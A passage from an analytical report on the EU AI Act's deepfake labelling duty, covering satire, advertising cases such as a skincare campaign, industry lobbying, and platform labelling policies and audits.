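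The group could instead include the clip in a half-hour comedy show that opens with a notice that AI made some of the scenes. This tells viewers that the show contains a deepfake but not which scene it is, so they may still believe the clip of the minister is real. If people can join the show late, the group should repeat the notice, for instance after each break. This approach works on television, in a theatre or in a podcast, but not for a clip that has to appear on its own in a feed.

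It could also hire an impressionist. The AI Act does not apply to a human performer, even one who fools everybody. This distinction is less arbitrary than it may seem, because very few performers can pass for a minister on camera, whereas a voice-cloning tool lets almost anyone try.

The case for a label seems stronger when a short clip shows a real minister on a public network. Anyone who stops watching after 20 seconds leaves with a false belief about government policy, and a stranger can easily cut off the ending and repost the rest. The group can still reasonably argue, on free-expression grounds, that a label that ruins the joke hampers enjoyment of the work. The joke about bus shelters is also unlikely to do lasting harm, and an authority should consider that before imposing a fine. But if the cloned minister announced on the morning of an election that polling stations would close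 two hours early, some viewers might stop watching before the punchline and stay at home.

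## When must an advertisement be labelled, and how have advertisers responded?

Advertising is the hardest commercial case because advertisers routinely make products look better than they are. A food photographer may brush a burger with oil and prop up the bun with cardboard, and few customers expect the burger they are served to look the same. The AI Act does not apply to these techniques, but if an AI system generates an equally flattering image of a burger, the restaurant may have to label it. In its Guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI-generated product image as a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for example by making the product look "more appealing" than in real life.

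Taken literally, this would cover most AI-made product pictures, since advertisers usually try to make products look better. The example is narrower if the picture must also "mislead". Suppose a furniture maker generates a picture of a sofa with the right shape, fabric and colour. The picture is arguably authentic even though nobody photographed the sofa, because the Commission's explanation of authenticity refers to the "actual appearance or use of objects". Warm evening light makes the sofa more attractive without misrepresenting it. A sensible test is whether a customer unpacking the sofa would feel that the picture had shown a better one.

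### The Commission's advertising examples

The Commission explains few of its examples, so some of the reasons in this table are inferences.

| Advertisement | Treatment | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real car in front of an AI-generated landscape | No label | The car itself looks as it does in reality |
| Talking mice arguing about cheese | No label | Mice can't talk, and nobody is misled |
| Product picture with corrected colours, a more attractive background or a different scale | Usually no label | The edits barely affect how people see the product |
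| AI image that makes a product look better than it is | Ordinary label | It misleads people about the product |
| Video with an AI-generated celebrity influencer | Ordinary label, unless the work is evidently creative | The celebrity never took part |
| Teleshopping-style video with simulated consumers using a product | Ordinary label | It is meant to persuade viewers to buy |
| Realistic synthetic influencer testing a sponsored product | Ordinary label | It only demonstrates what the product does |
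| Film trailer with a de-aged actor or a replica of a dead one | Lighter rule | It belongs to a fictional work |

Lewis Silkin concludes that the advertised product matters for labelling, while the scene around it usually does not. This distinction works well for the car, but less well when the scene is part of what the customer buys. For example, a hotel that generates a beach outside its bedroom window has changed the product. The Commission's tolerance for re-scaling has a similar limit, because a chocolate bar enlarged to the length of the forearm beside it gives a false idea of its size.

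The Commission is stricter about people, and treats an advertisement with an AI-generated celebrity as a deepfake even if all its claims about the product are true. Mishcon de Reya advises that AI-generated people who appear real very likely need a label, but that more vivid colours or a cleaner background probably do not.

Wettbewerbszentrale's *Kennzeichnung KI-generierter Inhalte* (2026), a guide from a German association that combats unfair competition, covers several pictures the Commission does not discuss. The association recommends a label for a photorealistic AI-generated woman on a beach in a swimwear advertisement, but not for a comic-strip version of her. It sees no need to label a clock tower wearing a hooded sweatshirt, because viewers would not think anyone had dressed a real tower. A generated picture of a ruined city centre should have a label if it advertises a book about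 war. Even an imitation oil painting might need a label if a company uses it to sell hand-painted portraits, because customers could take it for a real painting.

The association judges the swimwear picture as a viewer paying average attention would, and the tower as a reasonable audience would. Those standards are familiar from consumer law, but the Commission rejects the average person as the test for a deepfake. An advertiser that follows the German guide could therefore omit a label that the Commission would expect on a campaign that children or elderly people will see.

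AI-written advertising copy rarely needs a disclosure. The Commission excludes advertisements and product descriptions from the duty to label text unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. Bird & Bird warns that campaigns citing consumer surveys or other facts may count as informing the public. Human review before publication can also remove the duty, but the Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts. ZAW (2026), the German advertising federation, says a person will presumably always have reviewed an advertisement before publication. That is too optimistic, because a marketing manager who approves a slogan about eczema may not know the subject or have checked the claim.

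### When is an advertisement evidently creative?

The lighter rule for creative works, which allows a less intrusive label, sometimes applies to advertisements that contain deepfakes. The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA), which represents national self-regulatory bodies for advertising, wanted the rule to cover the whole industry. In a paper for the drafters of the Code, EASA (2025) referred to the "evidently creative" nature of advertising. The Commission accepts only that advertisements may qualify in "certain, specific situations".

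The film trailer is the only advertisement among the Commission's examples of creative works. A trailer exists to sell tickets, so a commercial purpose does not by itself disqualify an advertisement from the lighter rule. The Commission's excluded examples also suggest this, since it describes the synthetic influencer's video as "focused solely" on what the product can do.

Suppose a perfume maker uses an AI-generated actress in an advertisement. If she walks through a city made of glass and the bottle appears only in the last two seconds, the advertisement has a fair chance of qualifying as a creative work. If she sits at a dressing table and explains that the scent lasts for eight hours, it has almost no chance, because the Commission wants a deepfake that is both informative and creative to be treated as informative.

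Mishcon de Reya recommends the ordinary label as the default for commercial advertising. It would deny the lighter rule to any advertisement that is obviously meant to inform or sell, however creative, whereas the Commission excludes only content that is "exclusively" informative or commercial. The sporting-goods federation FESI is more hopeful, suggesting in the European Outdoor Group's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines that fictional worlds and stylised stories may qualify. FESI's reading fits the text better, but Mishcon's advice is safer and adds little burden. In a six-second online video, for example, it makes little difference whether the label is in the picture or beside it.

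### A skincare campaign

In October 2026, a cosmetics company advertises an anti-wrinkle cream on social media and on posters in several EU countries. The picture shows a woman of about 50 holding the bottle next to her cheek. A photographer shot the real bottle in a studio. An image generator made the woman, who does not exist, and the bathroom behind her. A designer then used AI to smooth the skin around her eyes.

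The bottle does not trigger the duty to label the advertisement, because it looks like the one in the shop. It would if the designer used AI to make thin plastic look like heavy glass. The bathroom does not trigger the duty either, because the company doesn't sell bathrooms.

The image of the woman needs a label. Under the Commission's reading, it is enough that such a woman could plausibly exist, and most viewers will assume that she posed for a photographer. The Commission also treats simulated consumers who use a product as deepfakes, and the cream appears to work on her face, which weakens any argument that she is part of the scenery, like the bathroom. The company's better argument is that she resembles no identifiable person, but this relies on a narrow reading of "existing" that the Commission rejects.

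The picture needs a label if the woman is synthetic, so smoothing the skin would matter only if the company hired a real model. The Commission lists "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" among the edits that may be too minor to require a label, so the designer could safely use AI to remove a stray hair. Smoothing wrinkles is different in this advertisement, because viewers look at the model's skin to judge the cream. The same edit in an advertisement for reading glasses would probably need no label.

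The picture demonstrates a product, so the company should use the ordinary label. The basic "AI" icon with the words "model generated with AI" would be more accurate than the "GENERATED" icon, because the bottle is real. Wettbewerbszentrale suggests considering "KI", the German abbreviation, partly because higher German courts have been sceptical of English advertising tags such as "#ad". ZAW accepts either abbreviation, but signatories of the Code generally have to use "AI".

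In online advertising, software often fits one picture into many formats, and ZAW tells its members that the label has to be visible in all of them. If the label is in the top right corner of the poster, a narrow banner cropped from the middle won't include it. The company therefore has to check each version, or place the label close enough to the woman's face that no crop shows her without it.

### A separate test for misleading advertising

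A company that labels its advertisement must still comply with EU consumer law, mainly the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits misleading advertising with or without AI. The test under consumer law is normally whether an advertisement deceives the average consumer and is likely to lead them to make a purchase or another decision they would not otherwise have made. An advertisement can be a deepfake even if it fools only some foreseeable viewers and has no effect on what they buy. An advertiser can meet the labelling duty by adding a disclosure, but usually has to change or withdraw a misleading advertisement. The following versions of the skincare advertisement show how the two tests can give different results.

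| Version | Label under Article 50(4)? | Misleading under consumer law? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic woman, accurate claim about the cream | Yes | Probably not |
| Real woman, wrinkles smoothed with AI | Probably | Probably, if the cream can't achieve that result |
| Real woman, wrinkles smoothed by hand | No | Probably, for the same reason |
| Cartoon woman, false claim that wrinkles vanish overnight | No | Yes |

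Wettbewerbszentrale confirms that retouching without AI needs no label, even though smoothing wrinkles by hand misleads customers just as much as smoothing them with AI. The labelling duty applies only to AI because it comes from an AI law, and consumer law already covers the harm from misleading customers.

The Commission's example of a flattering product image blurs the distinction between the labelling duty and consumer law. The test in that example is whether the picture misleads people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, which is close to the test in consumer law. An advertiser who concludes that a picture is misleading in this way should correct it, because it may still be unlawful with a label.

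Wettbewerbszentrale thinks courts might narrow the duty by requiring a label only if the deepfake could decisively influence the audience's behaviour. Advertisers would welcome this threshold, which would exempt a lot of harmless imagery. But the Act's definition contains no such condition. Consumer law already has a similar test, so the labelling duty would add much less to the rules on advertising if a court read one into the Act.

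The United Kingdom takes an approach closer to the one Wettbewerbszentrale has in mind. According to the law firm RPC's article *European Commission consults on Code of Practice on AI transparency obligations*, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority focuses on whether leaving out a disclosure would mislead the audience. A poster shown only in Manchester, with the synthetic woman and a truthful claim about the cream, might therefore need no label.

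### What the industry asked for

More than a year before the duty took effect, ZAW's entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Abwägende und praxistaugliche Auslegung sowie Anwendung der Transparenzpflicht für Deepfakes* (2025), called for practical guidelines to prevent an excessive disclosure duty. EASA set up a working group on AI in 2025 to develop common principles on when and how advertisers should disclose AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

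EASA's paper of 13 November 2025 contains the industry's most detailed legal argument. It supports the narrow reading of "existing", under which a generated image of a real film star would need a label but one of an invented person would not. EASA relies on the Act's wording and on the usual meaning of "deepfake", a fake of someone recognisable. It also reads "falsely" as requiring deception.

The paper also argues that if nearly every advertisement carries a label, people will stop noticing labels and may assume that anything without one is genuine, which fraudsters could exploit. Lewis Silkin raises a similar concern about fake celebrity endorsements for financial scams, since the people behind them won't add a label. Both effects are plausible, but EASA cites no figures for either. The concern about unlabelled fakes is also an argument against labelling in general, and narrowing the definition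 would not solve it. If only fakes of famous people needed labels, viewers could still wrongly trust an unlabelled fake.

Broadcasters also objected shortly before the Commission finalised its Guidelines. EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026), a June press release from the association of public broadcasters, reports a joint letter with private broadcasters and advertising sales houses. The signatories warned that the draft definition of a deepfake was too broad and would lead to systematic over-labelling of trusted media content.

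The industry got part of what it wanted. EASA's *Gen AI disclosure* (2026), a press release of 30 July, welcomed the advertising examples, especially those of minor edits, and the recognition that some advertisements may use the lighter rule. It regretted that the Commission tended to extend the concept of a deepfake beyond the Act's wording. EASA is now writing its own guidance for advertisers, which it hopes will prevent deception without tiring consumers with labels. FESI noted that it had not received the sector-specific guidance it had requested from the Commission.

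EASA's guidance could be useful, since the Code allows complementary standards for particular sectors. But the guidance cannot narrow the Act, and EASA has an interest in the outcome. Its members include 14 organisations representing advertisers, agencies, media and platforms, alongside 28 self-regulatory bodies, although it states that it is not a trade association.

### Advice and contracts since August

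The national associations' advice is more cautious than their lobbying. On 20 July, the day the Guidelines appeared, ZAW told its members to label realistic pictures of people and places even if they show no particular person or place, an interpretation EASA had opposed.

The most detailed advice since the duty took effect is a five-page guide published on 16 September by the Austrian branch of the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an online advertising association, and the law firm act legal Austria. Rijo (2026) reports in *Agencies, not clients, usually carry AI label duty, IAB Austria guide says* that the guide requires labels for cloned voices, fake testimonials and manipulated real places that look genuine. It exempts abstract graphics, cartoon characters and simple edits, including "classic retouching". The exemption for retouching needs a qualification for products such as skincare,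 where the retouched feature may be what the advertiser promises to improve.

The guide also recommends that companies in an advertising deal agree by contract who decides whether a label is needed, who adds it and who pays if it is missing. It normally treats the agency as responsible, so the agency will want the client to disclose any AI edits the client makes after delivery.

Mishcon de Reya also advises building checks into the creative process. Whenever someone proposes using AI, the agency would check whether the advertisement needs a label, much as it checks whether it has the rights to a song. The client would ask about AI at every review. This seems sensible because a label added at the end may cover part of the picture or spoil the message, and by then it may be too late to hire a real model.

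Advertisers disagree about whether the duty covers campaigns that were already running on 2 August. Under the Austrian guide, content made before that date loses its exemption once someone republishes it or shows it to viewers again. Rijo points out that, taken literally, this would cover an advertisement made in June every time it appears on a screen in September. Mishcon de Reya treats older advertisements as exempt even if companies republish them. This matches the Guidelines, under which the exemption for deepfakes depends on when the deployer made them. Following the Austrian guide is safer, especially for a long campaign that is easy to label.

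For radio advertisers, a spoken notice takes up paid airtime. In a July presentation, Radiozentrale (2026), which promotes radio advertising in Germany, suggested announcing that the next spot "was edited with the support of AI" (in translation). This may be too vague for a cloned voice, because listeners could think AI was used to remove background noise. Wettbewerbszentrale similarly advises against describing a chatbot as "supported by AI", because human customer service may use AI too. "The voice in this advertisement is AI-generated" is much clearer and takes about as long to say.

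Radiozentrale also describes a hypothetical case in which an agency delivers a spot with a realistic artificial voice and no notice. Two weeks after the spot airs, a listener complains or a journalist asks about it, and the radio station has to respond, but the legal duty still lies with the deployer. Stations therefore have a reason to ask agencies about AI before accepting a spot, even though Article 50(4) does not require them to.

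### Who has signed the Code?

On 26 August, the Japanese advertising group Dentsu announced that it had signed the Code, calling itself the first global marketing and advertising holding company to do so. It promised to work with clients to label "certain" AI-generated or manipulated content, and to introduce workflows, technical tools and staff training. Dentsu did not specify in the announcement which content it will label or how many campaigns this will affect.

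The Code is not the only way to comply, although Dentsu also called it the "only accredited standard" for demonstrating compliance. Dentsu's signature does not bind its clients, so a client that is the sole deployer can choose a label that does not follow the Code.

According to the European Commission's list of signatories, last updated on 18 November 2026, 219 organisations have signed the section for deployers. Besides Dentsu, they include seven offices of the agency network McCann, from Ljubljana to Tirana, and nine offices of the media agencies Universal Media and Initiative in the same part of Europe. This concentration suggests a coordinated regional decision more than an industry-wide trend. The holding companies WPP, Publicis, Omnicom and Havas are not listed under their own names.

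Few large advertisers have signed the Code. The better-known signatories include the jeweller Bulgari, the department store Breuninger, the airline Lufthansa and the energy company Iberdrola. The list is better evidence of interest in the Code than of compliance with the Act, because a signatory might not use synthetic people in its advertisements, and a company that has not signed might still label every deepfake it makes.

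By November 2026, India, China and New York also required labels on some advertisements, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). A company that runs the same advertisement in the EU and these places may find it easier to include a label in the original artwork than to maintain several versions.

### What might a label cost an advertiser?

Advertisers fear that a label will make customers trust an advertisement less. Lewis Silkin reports industry concern that labels on routine commercial imagery could reduce the value of campaigns. The day after the duty began, the marketing federation FEDMA published *EU AI Labeling rules* (2026), an opinion piece subtitled "Transparency Is not the same as Trust". Radiozentrale, by contrast, tells radio advertisers that a label in itself neither helps nor harms a spot, and that consumers accept AI but expect clear disclosure.

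Surveys give some support to both positions. In its January framework for disclosing AI in advertising, the American IAB (2026) cites a study in which 38% of respondents found AI-generated advertisements creative and 20% found them inauthentic. PPC Land reports that IAB research also found a 37-point gap between what advertisers assumed and how Generation Z consumers felt about such advertisements. Advertisers may therefore be poor judges of how their customers will react.

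These figures measure opinions about AI-generated advertisements, not the effect of a label. Survey opinions may not predict whether people click on an advertisement or buy the cream. To measure the label's effect, the cosmetics company could show the same picture to two randomly chosen groups, with the label visible to only one, and compare clicks and purchases. It would have to run the test outside the EU or with volunteers who know that they may see AI-made pictures, because it could not lawfully omit the label from an ordinary EU campaign.

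The number of advertisements affected is also uncertain. Lewis Silkin's *The EU's new AI labelling rules* (2026) quotes a celebrity manager who told The Guardian that AI makes 40% to 60% of the content from some big brands. This is one person's estimate, and much of that content may be backgrounds, colour correction or text that needs no label.

Synthetic people appeal to advertisers mainly because they are cheap. The cosmetics company saves a model's fee, travel and perhaps a day in the studio. If the label costs it less than that in lost sales, it should keep the synthetic woman and label her. If the label costs more, it can photograph a real customer without retouching her wrinkles. It could also use the synthetic woman without a label, which is tempting only if the company thinks it is unlikely to be caught.

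## What must platforms do, and how have they responded?

A platform that only hosts other people's deepfakes does not have to label them under Article 50(4). The duty falls on the deployer, and in paragraph 16 of the Guidelines the European Commission explains that a service that only hosts or transmits content has no authority over the AI system that made it. If a company posts a deepfake of a politician on YouTube, the company has to label it, not YouTube. Large platforms do have duties concerning deceptive media under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online intermediaries, but these leave them much more choice.

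### When does the AI Act bind a platform?

Some platforms label users' posts anyway, and the Commission confirms that this does not make them deployers. If it did, each label would bring a legal duty, which would discourage platforms from labelling. The Commission also "strongly" encourages hosts to preserve labels and marks applied by others, but the AI Act does not penalise hosts that remove them.

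A platform's position changes when it supplies or uses an AI system itself.

| What the platform does | Role under the AI Act | Duty under Article 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts a deepfake that a user made with another company's tool | None | None |
| Adds its own label to that deepfake | None | None |
| Offers users an image generator under its own name | Provider | Machine-readable mark |
| Makes a deepfake for its own marketing with another company's tool | Deployer | Label |
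| Makes a deepfake for its own marketing with its own generator | Provider and deployer | Mark and label |

The roles are less clear when a platform's software alters an advertisement by itself. PPC Land (2026) reports that in June 2026 the outdoor retailer REI confirmed that Meta had enrolled it in an AI personalisation tool without its knowledge. The tool altered a photograph of a bicycle, and the deformed result ran on Instagram for about a week. If the same thing happened to a European bicycle shop after 2 August, and the altered picture was realistic enough to mislead customers about the bicycle, there would be a strong case that Meta was the deployer, because the shop never decided to use the tool. Meta could argue that the shop accepted its terms and could have switched the tool off. That argument would be much stronger if the shop knew about the tool and left it on.

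### What the Digital Services Act adds

The DSA puts extra duties on platforms with more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Articles 34 and 35 require them to identify, assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, public security or public health. Under Article 35(1)(k), their measures can include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, and giving users an easy way to indicate such content.

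The DSA lists marking deepfakes as one of several possible measures, so a very large platform that leaves one unlabelled does not automatically breach it. But the platform's measures as a whole must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. A platform that labelled nothing would presumably have to show that it dealt with the risk in another way, for example by removing deceptive videos or recommending them to fewer people.

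Other EU texts make labelling harder to avoid in practice. As Rijsbosch and colleagues explain, the Commission's 2024 election guidelines recommend that very large platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the label when users reshare them. Signatories of the 2025 Code of Conduct on Disinformation, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have committed to policies against manipulative uses of generative AI.

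Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA covers more content than Article 50(4) of the AI Act because it applies regardless of who made the content or what tool they used. It includes, for example, a clip from a realistic war game that a user passes off as footage of an air strike. A private citizen who posts a deepfake of their town's mayor probably has no duty to label it, but a very large platform may still have to address the risk. For much of what people see on social media, the platform's label is therefore the only one they can expect.

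Platforms' own terms can fill the same gap. YouTube, for example, tells creators to disclose realistic AI-made content whether or not they earn money from it, and Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to enforce their terms diligently. Platforms are less likely to have to remove a post because it lacks a label. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite legal scholars who doubt that breaching the AI Act's disclosure rules would trigger a duty to remove content.

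### What creators must disclose

Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded the rules of four platforms in early August 2026. Several platforms look for signals that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The standard attaches signed information about a file's origin to the file.

| Platform | What creators must disclose | What the platform detects | Where the label sits |
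|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio | Output of Meta's AI tools, industry-standard signals | Some labels on the post, others only in the description |
| TikTok | AI-made or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people | Output of TikTok's AI effects, C2PA signals | On the post |
| X | No specific requirement, though a label is available | Some AI content, by a method X does not specify | On the post |
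| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | Output of YouTube's AI tools, C2PA signals, an internal detection system | Some labels on the video, others only in the description |

None of these rules uses the legal definition of a deepfake. Three of the platforms base their rules on whether content looks realistic, which is simpler for creators but does not always give the same result as the legal definition. The biggest gap was on Instagram, where the rule did not cover still images. A professional photographer who posted a fake picture of a burning refinery in August had to label it under the AI Act, even though Instagram did not require a label.

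Instagram has since become stricter. According to *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from the marketing company Billo, Instagram has required an "AI-generated profile" label on profiles that feature an AI-generated person since 31 August, and it does not recommend such profiles without the label. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reported on 2 December that the platform was giving creators more responsibility for labeling AI-generated images as well as videos.

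A label only on a synthetic influencer's profile does not satisfy Article 50(4), because someone who sees one of the influencer's videos while scrolling may never open the profile.

YouTube has made its AI labels more prominent this year and begun to label some photorealistic AI content that creators have not disclosed, according to Satish M (2026) in *AI Labels Everywhere*. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube labels AI-generated music* that in October the platform also began to identify AI-generated songs in YouTube Music and its main app. This measure goes further than Article 50(4) in one respect, because many such songs are not deepfakes. It could also help listeners who would otherwise mistake a cloned voice for the singer's own.

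TikTok gives creators the most freedom in how they label, since they may use a clear caption, watermark or sticker instead of its standard label. Relying on a caption can cause trouble for professionals, because viewers may overlook it under a video. In July TikTok joined the steering committee of C2PA. Gutelle (2026) expects this to spread the C2PA standard, but doubts that TikTok's efforts to teach users about AI will achieve much while posting AI-made videos there remains easy and profitable.

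X has changed the most of the four platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a UK parliamentary briefing from January 2026 which found that X had no specific AI labels and relied on Community Notes, the corrections that users write beneath posts. By August, X had a general AI label and a separate one for content from its own model, Grok. X also prohibits some categories of synthetic media, but it is the only one of the four that does not tell creators to disclose AI use.

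Several other platforms acted within days of 2 August, mostly against low-quality AI content rather than deepfakes specifically. On 30 July LinkedIn added a button that lets users report a post that "seems like AI slop", according to Gupta's *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (2026). Two days later Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Reddit has no platform-wide rule and leaves the matter to individual communities, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*.

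Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, discusses the platforms' retreat from AI slop alongside the start of the EU duty. The timing suggests that the AI Act played a part, but the Act doesn't require a host to demote anything, and users had their own reasons to complain about slop. Demotion may even discourage honest labelling, because a small company that expects fewer people to see its video if it admits to using AI has a reason to keep quiet. Instagram's rule for profiles instead penalises the ones that don't disclose.

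### What advertisers must disclose

Google and Meta, which sell both advertising and AI tools for making it, have put their labels where few people will see them. On 9 July, Google began letting advertisers declare their use of AI through a setting in five advertising products. Users can find this information in a panel called "How this ad was made" on Search, YouTube and Discover. PPC Land reports that Google tells advertisers in its documentation that they are responsible for disclosure and that using the setting does not guarantee compliance with any particular regulation.

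Meta automatically labels advertisements made or significantly edited with some of its own AI tools, such as Image Generation. According to Billo, it now also labels ads when metadata shows that the advertiser used another company's tool. Since June 2026, the "AI info" label for Meta's own tools has been in the "About this ad" section, behind the three-dot menu.

It is less clear what Meta asks of advertisers themselves. Compare the Cloud describes disclosure on Facebook and Instagram advertisements as "mandatory and automatic" since 1 June, and adds that undisclosed AI content is now a leading reason Meta rejects advertisements. PPC Land, writing in late July, points out that Meta's statement on the Code mentions no setting for advertisers to declare AI content. Both accounts can be right if Meta relies mainly on detection, but then advertisers can't count on Meta to label files that carry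 no metadata.

### Can users rely on a platform's labelling tool?

In paragraph 126 of the Guidelines, the Commission accepts that deployers can meet their duty with a very large platform's labelling tool, as long as the tool produces a clear and distinguishable disclosure. Using the tool meets the duty only for content on that platform. The deployer also stays responsible for the label, so a company is still liable if an employee forgets to switch on the setting in TikTok.

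Whether a platform's label is enough therefore depends largely on where it appears. A language school in Turin might clone a television chef's voice and face for a video course and promote the course with the same clip on TikTok and YouTube. TikTok puts its label directly on the post, so the school can probably rely on it. On YouTube, the school has to check that the label appears on the video itself, because a label in the description may take one or two clicks to reveal and would not be enough.

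If the school pays to run the clip as an advertisement on Instagram, Meta's label is inadequate because people have to open a menu to find it. Google's panel has the same weakness. The school should put its own label in the picture itself and treat the platforms' labels as an addition.

Waiting for a platform to detect the clip automatically would be even riskier. The Commission's concession covers tools that deployers use to label their own content and doesn't mention automatic detection. An automatic label might also appear only after the first viewers have watched the clip, or never.

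### How many AI posts carry a label?

The 2025 audits provide a baseline from before the duty took effect. The news outlet Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators, which should have been the easiest to recognise.

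Audits of posts that users had published themselves had similar results. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that when the research group AI Forensics examined top search results in June 2025, about half of the AI-made posts on TikTok and fewer than a quarter of those on Instagram carried a label. Creators had added most of the labels. A follow-up that August found that TikTok itself had labelled only 1% of the posts from TikTok accounts run by automated AI tools.

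Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on 21 September, seven weeks after the duty began. They used ten AI tools to generate 17 photorealistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from empty accounts. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

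| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | No test |
| Pinterest | 67% | No test |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | No test | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |

Instagram's rate rose from 14% to 82%, but the two tests used different files. The September results include five files from the three companies whose tools Indicator had used, and Instagram labelled all five. Five files are too few to measure a rate, but Instagram has very probably improved. The experiment can't show whether the AI Act was the reason.

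The platforms missed some files even though 15 of the 17 carried a signal that the researchers could read with freely available tools. All four platforms recognised files from Google's Gemini. TikTok missed every file from OpenAI and Runway, and X missed every file from Adobe and from CapCut, the video editor that belongs to TikTok's owner. In March, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, had pointed out the same problem in Indicator's results. LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised, even though Meta AI had recorded their origin in a standard metadata field.

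Platforms also removed signals that others could have used to identify deepfakes. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts from the platforms, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own detectors could still find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. If someone downloads a deepfake from one platform and uploads it to another, the second platform may therefore have little to detect.

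Upload tests measure how well platforms recognise content that still carries its marks. People who want to deceive can remove the marks or choose a tool that adds none, so results for ordinary feeds better reflect what users see. Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (March 2026) found a visible label on only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation across the platforms it studied. The unlabelled material included videos of AI avatars posing as medical professionals.

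Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 75 posts in their late August sample to be deepfakes. Platforms had applied an AI label to 33% of them, a higher share than in the first study. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the first looked for misinformation and the second for anything that met the definition of a deepfake, true or false. The August sample is also small, and some of its deepfakes were older than the duty. Still, two thirds without a platform label is a poor result for content that the DSA specifically mentions.

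Neither figure measures breaches of Article 50(4), partly because private individuals probably posted much of the content. Deployers might also have embedded labels in the pictures themselves, and Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded those labels separately. A label included in these counts does not necessarily satisfy the Act either, because Instagram and YouTube show some labels only in the description.

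The evidence on advertisements comes from Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software. In September 2026, it ran 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram ads through its detector, which flagged 3,379 as AI-made or AI-altered. Only two of those mentioned AI in the ad text (Rijo, 2026, *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*). About 70% of the fakes the company classified were photorealistic, and 46% showed a person.

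The 3,377 advertisements did not necessarily break the law. Resemble AI could not establish where most of them ran, and many may never have appeared in the EU. Some had only an AI-made background, which usually needs no label, and a label in the picture or in Meta's menu would not appear in the advertising text. The company also profits if advertisers worry about undetected AI. But even if its detector was wrong half the time, disclosure in the text would be extremely rare. Resemble AI also checked 971 files for metadata about their origin and found none in any of them, so a platform that relies on metadata would have missed them all.

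The platforms could answer some of these questions by publishing their own figures. Compare the Cloud reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, but it is hard to judge what share of AI-made videos gets labelled without knowing how many are on TikTok. The DSA requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found no way to search it for labels. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown of decisions on synthetic media, and in 99.97% of those Instagram had removed or demoted the content.

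### Who signed the Code?

About 190 organisations had signed the voluntary Code of Practice by the end of July 2026, and 266 had signed by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Google announced its signature on 24 July. Meta followed on 28 July, the day after the Commission closed its initial list, but said it had confirmed the decision earlier that week.

Google, Meta and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, have signed only Section 1, for providers. (The Commission's text names Google under Section 1, although Google's row in the table is blank.) This commits them to marking the images, video, audio and text their generators produce, but not to labelling the deepfakes they make for their own marketing. Neither section commits a platform, such as Meta's Instagram, to label what its users post.

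Several large platforms appear in neither list, including TikTok and its owner ByteDance, X and its sister company xAI, Snap, Pinterest, Reddit, Amazon and Apple. The Act still applies to them wherever they are providers or deployers. As non-signatories, they should expect more questions from supervisors.

Some companies that have not signed the Code still mark their output. In the September experiment, files from Grok and CapCut carried both ordinary metadata and C2PA credentials, while the researchers found only ordinary metadata in the image from Meta AI. More platforms could read the marks from Grok and CapCut than those from Meta, one of the Code's best-known signatories. Meta may have used a watermark that the researchers' tools could not read, and providers of existing systems had until 2 December to comply.

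### Google's and Meta's reservations

Both companies criticised the rules in the statements announcing their signatures. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) argued that adding regulatory complexity while technical solutions are still evolving could conflict with Europe's goals of competitiveness and simplification. Massin also argued that people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping labels and legal disclosures flood the internet. Meta's Markus Reinisch likewise called for "clarity, rather than more confusion" and warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex for providers.

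The concern about overlapping labels is reasonable, because an advertisement might carry an EU icon in the picture, a platform's label above it and a further notice in a menu, all with different wording. Too many labels might also make people pay less attention to them, though experiments would need to test this.

But Google and Meta are partly responsible for the clutter of labels. Each platform has designed its own, with its own terms and placement, and any of them could adopt the free EU icons. Article 50(4) also requires labels only for deepfakes and certain texts, not for everything made or edited with AI. Judging by the audits, Instagram and YouTube users are more likely to see a deepfake with no platform label than one with too many.

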